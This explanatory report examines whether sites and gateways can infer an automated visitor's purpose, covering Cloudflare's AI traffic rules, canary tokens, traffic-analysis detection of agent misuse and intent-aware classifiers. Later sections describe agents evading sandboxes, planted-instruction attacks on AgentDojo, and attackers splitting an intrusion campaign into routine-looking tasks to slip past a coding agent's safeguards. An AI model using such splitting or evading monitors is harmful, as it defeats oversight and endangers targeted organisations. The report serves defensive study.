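Many wrongly blocked visitors will never appeal because they don't know a filter stopped them. Of the 110 blocked sites that Gundelach and colleagues found on the network of Akamai, another large filtering company, 103 returned a page with no recognisable sign of a filtering product. A customer who saw such a page might reasonably think the shop's website was broken and buy the grinder elsewhere.

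## Can a visitor's purpose be read from its requests?

Some wrongful blocks would remain even if a filter could perfectly distinguish programs from people, because a permitted program and a forbidden one can behave identically. Suppose a shop's gateway records two visits on the same afternoon:

| | Account A | Account B |
|---|---|---|
| Client | A hosted shopping assistant | The same assistant |
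| Search | "coffee grinder under $50" | "coffee grinder under $50" |
| Pages opened | Eight grinders | The same eight grinders |
| Time between pages | 4 to 7 seconds | 4 to 7 seconds |
| Purchase | None | None |

A shopper uses an AI assistant to compare grinders at an online shop before she buys one. A competitor runs 5,000 accounts through the same assistant. Each account opens eight product pages a day, and together they copy all 40,000 of the shop's prices.

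No filter can separate A from B using these records alone, because any rule treats identical records alike. Let *x* stand for the record. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the visitor is the collector:

odds after seeing *x* = odds before × *P*(*x* | collector) / *P*(*x* | shopper)

Suppose the collector makes 5 of every 100 visits with this kind of record, so the odds are 5 to 95 before the gateway examines the record. Both kinds of visitor are equally likely to produce *x*, so the fraction equals 1 and the odds don't change. If the shop blocked every such visit, it would turn away 19 visits by shoppers' agents for each visit by the collector.

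*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unapproved AI agents on company computers, tested a real pair of this kind. An agent and its "behavioural twin" ran the same script in the same way and differed only in the remote service they contacted. Rules based on behaviour alone flagged both programs or neither. A detector that also looked up the service's address flagged only the agent. The shop can't use this method because A and B use the same service.

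### What more evidence reveals

The shop can look beyond a single visit. The easiest evidence to add is the number of pages each account requests, which takes only a counter to track. This would expose a collector that read 40,000 prices from one account, but not one that kept each account to eight pages a day, which is normal for a shopper.

Measuring breadth, the range of products an account opens, takes a longer record. Account B opens 240 pages in a month, and if the collector assigned them at random, they might include curtains, car tyres and baby food. Most shoppers have narrower interests, though somebody furnishing a flat might not. The collector could also avoid detection by keeping each account to one department. To measure breadth, the shop has to store what every customer looked at, and those records could reveal an illness or a pregnancy.

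The timing of requests can reveal a schedule, for example if thousands of accounts become active at three every morning. But a shopper can ask an assistant to check a price each morning, and a data collector can vary its hours. A long record of request times may also show when a customer sleeps or goes on holiday.

Links between accounts reveal the most. Suppose the shop finds that the 5,000 accounts share a few payment cards and examines their visits together. If 5,000 shoppers each picked eight products at random, their choices would overlap, and they would open only about 63% of the catalogue:

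1 − (1 − 8/40,000)^5,000 ≈ 0.63

A group of accounts that opens every product exactly once a day almost certainly has a single coordinator. Real shoppers would open fewer different products, since many want the same popular ones.

The shop can run this test only after it has found the group, and searching for links among all its customers produces mistakes. With 100,000 accounts there are about 5 billion pairs, so wrongly linking one pair in a million would create 5,000 false links, for instance between relatives who share a card or colleagues who share an office connection. The shop would also have to store identifying details about every customer to find a few collectors. A filtering company that linked accounts across many sites could assemble a much fuller picture of each person. Anonymous credentials prevent this kind of linking by design, so a shop that adopted them to protect privacy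 would lose its best evidence against the collector.

Even correctly linking the accounts to one coordinator doesn't reveal the coordinator's purpose. The accounts might belong to a competitor, a price-comparison site or a consumer group studying inflation. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes the same problem for agents that run many apparently independent accounts and for scrapers that collect material for resale. The affected site has a record of the activity but no direct way to connect it to the operator. The shop can still enforce a rule against copying the whole catalogue, because that rule applies whatever the motive.

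### Which violations a site can observe

Sites' rules differ in how much of a violation takes place on the site:

| Rule | What the site can observe | What happens elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| No password guessing | Failed logins across many accounts | Any later use of a stolen account |
| No hoarding of stock | Items held in carts and never paid for | Nothing the rule depends on |
| No buying for resale | The purchase | The resale |
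| No training on the site's pages | The download | The training |
| No resale of the site's data | The download | The sale |

Password guessing and hoarding directly harm the site. If one visitor puts all 50 of a shop's discounted grinders in a cart every hour and never pays, the shop can limit the cart or release the stock without knowing the visitor's purpose. This may occasionally inconvenience a café owner who wants to buy 50 grinders, but the shop doesn't need to guess what the visitor will do later.

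Buying for resale is harder to identify. An order for 20 grinders gives the shop some reason to suspect a reseller, but 20 orders for one grinder each may give it none. A download for training or data resale looks like any other download. The company may not have decided how to use the page when it downloads it, and it can change its mind a year later. Analyzing the original request could not then reveal the purpose, which did not exist when the request arrived.

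### How Cloudflare assigns a purpose

Cloudflare nevertheless lets sites set rules by purpose. In July 2026 it divided AI traffic into three categories (*Your site, your rules*, 2026). Search covers bots that store a site's content to answer questions about it later. Agent covers automated visits made for a person, usually in real time, including fetchers such as ChatGPT-User and browsing agents such as Claude operating Chrome. Training covers crawlers that take content to train or fine-tune a model. Even customers with free accounts can allow each category, block it everywhere, or block it only on pages with ads, according to Cloudflare's *New options to manage AI traffic*.

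On September 15, 2026, Cloudflare began blocking Training and Agent traffic by default on pages with ads, while still allowing Search. These defaults apply to domains that join Cloudflare from that date. Search Engine Journal, citing a Cloudflare press release, reported that they would also apply to existing free customers who had not changed their settings. Cloudflare reasons that a site owner who puts ads on a page wants a person to see it, and that search is the use most likely to send visitors back to the site.

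A gateway can easily check whether a page carries ads, so this part of the policy is practical. But the rule is a crude guide to what a shop wants, because it blocks a recognised shopping assistant on a product page with an ad even if the shopper intends to buy. PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Agents From Ad-Supported Pages* reported that this puts shoppers' comparison tools in conflict with the sites they depend on. It added that site owners could block agents but had no directive to tell them to stay away.

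Cloudflare now also applies the strictest applicable rule when deciding whether to admit a crawler with several purposes, such as one that gathers pages for both search and training. A site that blocks Training therefore also blocks Googlebot, Applebot and BingBot, even if it allows Search, and could lose many of its visitors. Cloudflare wants operators to run separate crawlers so that site owners don't have to choose between blocking training and keeping search traffic. PPC Land's *Cloudflare bot submissions grow 7 times since 2023 as review turns automatic* reports that by August 21 Cloudflare had also set four disclosure requirements that determine whether a mixed-purpose crawler can avoid the block.

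Cloudflare cannot tell from a single Googlebot request whether Google will use the page for training, so it cannot block only the training downloads. Its rule for mixed-purpose crawlers has to apply to the whole crawler. Separate crawlers for search and training would make the site owner's choice easier, but the owner would still have to trust Google not to train on pages its search crawler had collected.

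### How much the labels rest on declarations

The labels for known bots come largely from their operators. An operator applies through a form in Cloudflare's dashboard, according to Cloudflare's *Verified bots*. PPC Land reports that the operator selects one or more behaviours for the bot on this form and declares what it will keep and share. Cloudflare then validates the bot's identity by technical means. Verification now confirms only identity, and access depends on the bot's classification and the site's policy, according to Help Net Security's *Cloudflare changes AI crawler access rules* (2026).

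Cloudflare can check the name of a bot in the directory much more reliably than its purpose. It could catch some falsely stated purposes by looking at a bot's traffic. For example, a bot registered for making link previews would look suspicious if it downloaded 40,000 product pages. But a search crawler and a training crawler can download the same pages at the same speed, so Cloudflare couldn't tell from their traffic if one was registered as the other.

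One of the directory's 11 behaviours, "Data Collection", includes price scraping and competitive intelligence, so an honest competitor could register its collector there. The collector in the example has no reason to register, because it uses a shopping assistant. If Cloudflare recognises the assistant, it labels the collector's visit Agent, the same label it gives the shopper's. According to Biometric Update, the directory had passed 800 entries by November and was receiving about 50 applications a week. Most operators that register presumably want sites to recognise them.

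Cloudflare is also trying to attach a rule on later use to each visit. A site can now state one of three levels in robots.txt:

- **Immediate:** the bot may interact with the page but may not store or reuse anything.
- **Reference:** the bot may index the page, quote excerpts and link back.
- **Full:** the bot may summarise and reproduce the page.

These levels express the owner's preference and do not block anyone. Cloudflare has proposed a request header in which the operator would state the level it will respect. A signature could prove who made that promise, but not that the operator will keep it.

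Cloudflare's main sanction is to remove an operator's verified status if it discovers that the operator's bot has abused these signals. The bot could then lose access to many sites at once, which is a serious threat to Google or OpenAI. But the sanction only works if somebody discovers the abuse, and the July announcement does not explain how Cloudflare would detect training on a company's own computers. Cloudflare also concedes that its system may only cover visitors who can accept being identifiable.

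### Controls for individual personal agents

In November 2026 Cloudflare added controls for individual personal agents, announced in *See the agents, set the terms* (2026). A site can allow each supported agent, block it or block it only on pages with ads, and can also set a general policy for agents. The controls correct one fault of the September defaults, because a shop can now let in an agent that brings it customers while keeping the others out.

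The site also gets a list of the recognised agents that visit it, with the number of requests from each. Selecting an agent shows which pages it requested and which networks it used, according to AiSeek's *Cloudflare adds personal-agent analytics across security and account-abuse tools* (2026). Cloudflare's tool for linking assistants to accounts also shows which assistants have acted for an account before, so an analyst can notice when an account that has never used an assistant logs in through one.

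These controls distinguish products and accounts, which is useful against a stolen account, but they do not distinguish purposes. If A and B both use a supported assistant, the setting for that assistant treats them alike, and each account's history shows a customer who has always used it. The account view also covers only logins and sign-ups, not the product pages that the collector came to read.

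Another limit, according to Cloudflare's changelog, is that requests from assistants Cloudflare does not recognise "appear as ordinary traffic". A site may still flag those requests through its bot score, but it cannot apply a setting specific to that assistant. Once a shop blocked a recognised assistant, a collector could switch to an unrecognised one. Trusted Agent Delegation would help a shop limit each of an assistant's users, but it would not reveal why a user wanted the prices.

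### Other routes to the same content

Suppose a magazine publishes a review of coffee grinders and blocks every training crawler. A developer could still get the review from an archive, from another site that copied it, or from a company licensed to republish it. A search engine that the magazine allows may also pass excerpts to a chatbot. The magazine's gateway receives none of these later requests.

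Blocking can still matter, because other routes may be slower, more expensive or less complete. When Cloudflare blocked the disguised client it attributed to Perplexity, Perplexity's answers became less specific and drew on other websites. For new pages that nobody had copied, the block removed most of the answers' value. Blocking would probably have less effect on answers about a famous review that dozens of sites had quoted.

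Whether a developer broke a rule against training also depends on which copy it used. If the magazine licensed the review to a news service, and the news service allowed training, the developer may have permission to train on that copy. The magazine cannot settle this from its own traffic records, even complete ones. It has to examine contracts, training data or the model's output.

A site can examine a chatbot's output by planting canary tokens, unusual details in its pages that it can later look for in the chatbot's answers. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) links each token to the scraper that received it, then questions chatbots about the site. If a chatbot repeats a token, the linked scraper probably supplied its content. This could expose a company that collects pages under one name and provides them to a chatbot with a different name.

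Canary tokens can produce false positives and false negatives, but they are better at proving some kinds of use than at ruling them out. A chatbot may invent a word that happens to match a token, or describe a real organisation with a similar name. It may also have the page's content but not mention the token, so the researchers ask a follow-up question. A model could learn from the magazine's writing without repeating a planted detail, and if a competitor uses the shop's prices only internally, the shop has no chatbot to question.

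### Inferring intent from encrypted traffic

A site sees only what an agent does on that site. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, tested an observer with a wider view, in the position of a company's network administrator. This observer sees all of an agent's connections, including those to its language model, but cannot read the encrypted contents.

The researchers recorded 3,114 runs of agents performing 20 tasks. Three of the tasks involved misuse: attacking a web application, writing malicious code and evading a sandbox (a restricted environment for running software). They trained 13 existing traffic-analysis methods on details such as the size, direction and timing of packets, then tested them on 209 other runs, of which 20 were malicious.

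All 13 methods were at least 90% accurate, but a method that flagged nothing would also have scored 90.4%. Seven methods caught fewer than half of the malicious runs. Deep Fingerprinting, one of the better methods, caught 17 of the 20 malicious runs and wrongly flagged 2 of the 189 harmless ones. In a company where one run in a thousand was malicious, about 93% of Deep Fingerprinting's alerts would still be for harmless work. Because the test included only 20 malicious runs, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 97%.

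In the results for individual tasks, four methods caught nearly all the web attacks but none of the runs that wrote malicious code or tried to evade a sandbox. A web attack produces distinctive traffic as the agent scans a site and tries known weaknesses. Writing malicious code produces much the same traffic as writing ordinary code, since the difference lies in what the code does. This matches the division between a visitor's conduct on a website and its later use of what it obtains there. The training data also covered the same three kinds of misuse, so the test doesn't show how the methods would handle a new kind.

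Li and colleagues also tested how well the methods sort runs into five broad kinds of activity, such as answering general questions or assessing scientific evidence. The best method was right 72.7% of the time. The methods often confused those two, which both involve searching, reading and writing an answer.

Traffic between the agent and its language model was especially useful for this sorting. For eight of the methods, average accuracy rose by 5.6 percentage points when the researchers kept only that traffic and fell by 4.3 points when they removed it. A shop never receives that traffic and receives only its own small share of the rest, so inferring a visitor's purpose would probably be harder for the shop than for the administrator.

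### Reading prompts and tool calls

A gateway inside a company can read what the user asks an agent to do and which tools the agent calls. Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, measured how much this helps. The researchers, who work for Microsoft, built a benchmark of 887 interactions with 35 invented company agents. A classifier had to sort each interaction into one of four classes:

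- **Benign:** the request fits the agent's job.
- **Out of scope:** the request is honest but belongs to some other job, as when an employee asks a travel assistant to review a contract.
- **Abusive:** the user deliberately tries to make the agent do a different job, without attacking its security.
- **Malicious:** the interaction includes an explicit attack, such as an attempt to steal data.

The researchers varied the information the classifier received about the agent. In one condition, it received a structured profile of the agent's purpose, permitted tasks, tools, data and prohibited behaviour. A language model had extracted this profile from the company's policies and the agent's settings.

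| Information given to the classifier | Average F1 | F1, out of scope | F1, benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| The interaction alone | 43% | 2% | 60% |
| The interaction, policies and settings | 45% | 8% | 64% |
| The interaction and the profile | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The interaction alone was almost useless for recognising an out-of-scope request, because a request to review a contract, for example, isn't suspicious in itself. The classifier needed to know what the agent was for. The last improvement is surprisingly large, since the profile came from the same policies and settings that the classifier in the second row had received. That classifier may have struggled to find the relevant rules in long documents, or the profile may have resembled the plan from which the researchers had generated the test cases. The test cases were synthetic, and real company policies would probably be longer and less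 consistent.

Copty and colleagues then tested detectors on completed runs from AgentDojo, the benchmark that Kodathala used for his banking test. Each detector received the agent's tool calls, their results and the final answer, and had to flag runs in which a planted instruction had succeeded. The detector with a purpose profile caught 93.3% of the 2,480 successful attacks, but 24% of its alerts were wrong. AlignmentCheck, an existing tool that compares an agent's actions with the user's request, caught 91.2%, and only 4% of its alerts were wrong.

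Those figures use one fixed alert threshold. Across all thresholds, the profile did better, with a 94.9% chance of scoring a run with a successful attack higher than a run without one, compared with 90.9% for AlignmentCheck. But only 97 of the 10,536 runs contained no attack, so the test is weak evidence of how often either detector would interrupt ordinary work.

These results are encouraging for a company that knows what its own agents should do, but a public website has no such profile of a stranger's agent. It could ask the agent's maker to disclose the user's prompt. That would considerably reduce the user's privacy, and the prompt is also a client's own claim about itself. The competitor behind account B could type "find me a good coffee grinder under $50" into each of its 5,000 accounts, and the prompts would then match the shoppers' as closely as the requests do.

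### Harmful tasks in harmless pieces

The collector succeeds by splitting one forbidden task into 5,000 permitted ones, and the same method works against gateways that can read everything. Copty and colleagues point out that an agent can use its authorised tools for an unauthorised purpose.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was state-backed had used Anthropic's coding agent to try to break into about 30 organisations. The attackers divided the work into small technical tasks that looked routine out of context, and told the model it was helping with legitimate security testing. Anthropic could examine the prompts as well as the traffic. It detected the campaign and banned the accounts, but said that a small number of the intrusions had succeeded.

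A gateway has a better chance against this method if it examines a series of requests together. It might notice that an agent has listed a company's servers, tested their passwords and then searched for customer records, even if each step has an innocent explanation. But a security team with permission to test those servers would make the same requests, so the gateway would also need a reliable record of who authorised the work. An attacker can also spread the steps over several accounts or use models from different companies. To reconstruct the task, those companies would have to share and link their users' prompts, which usually reveal far more than a list of products.
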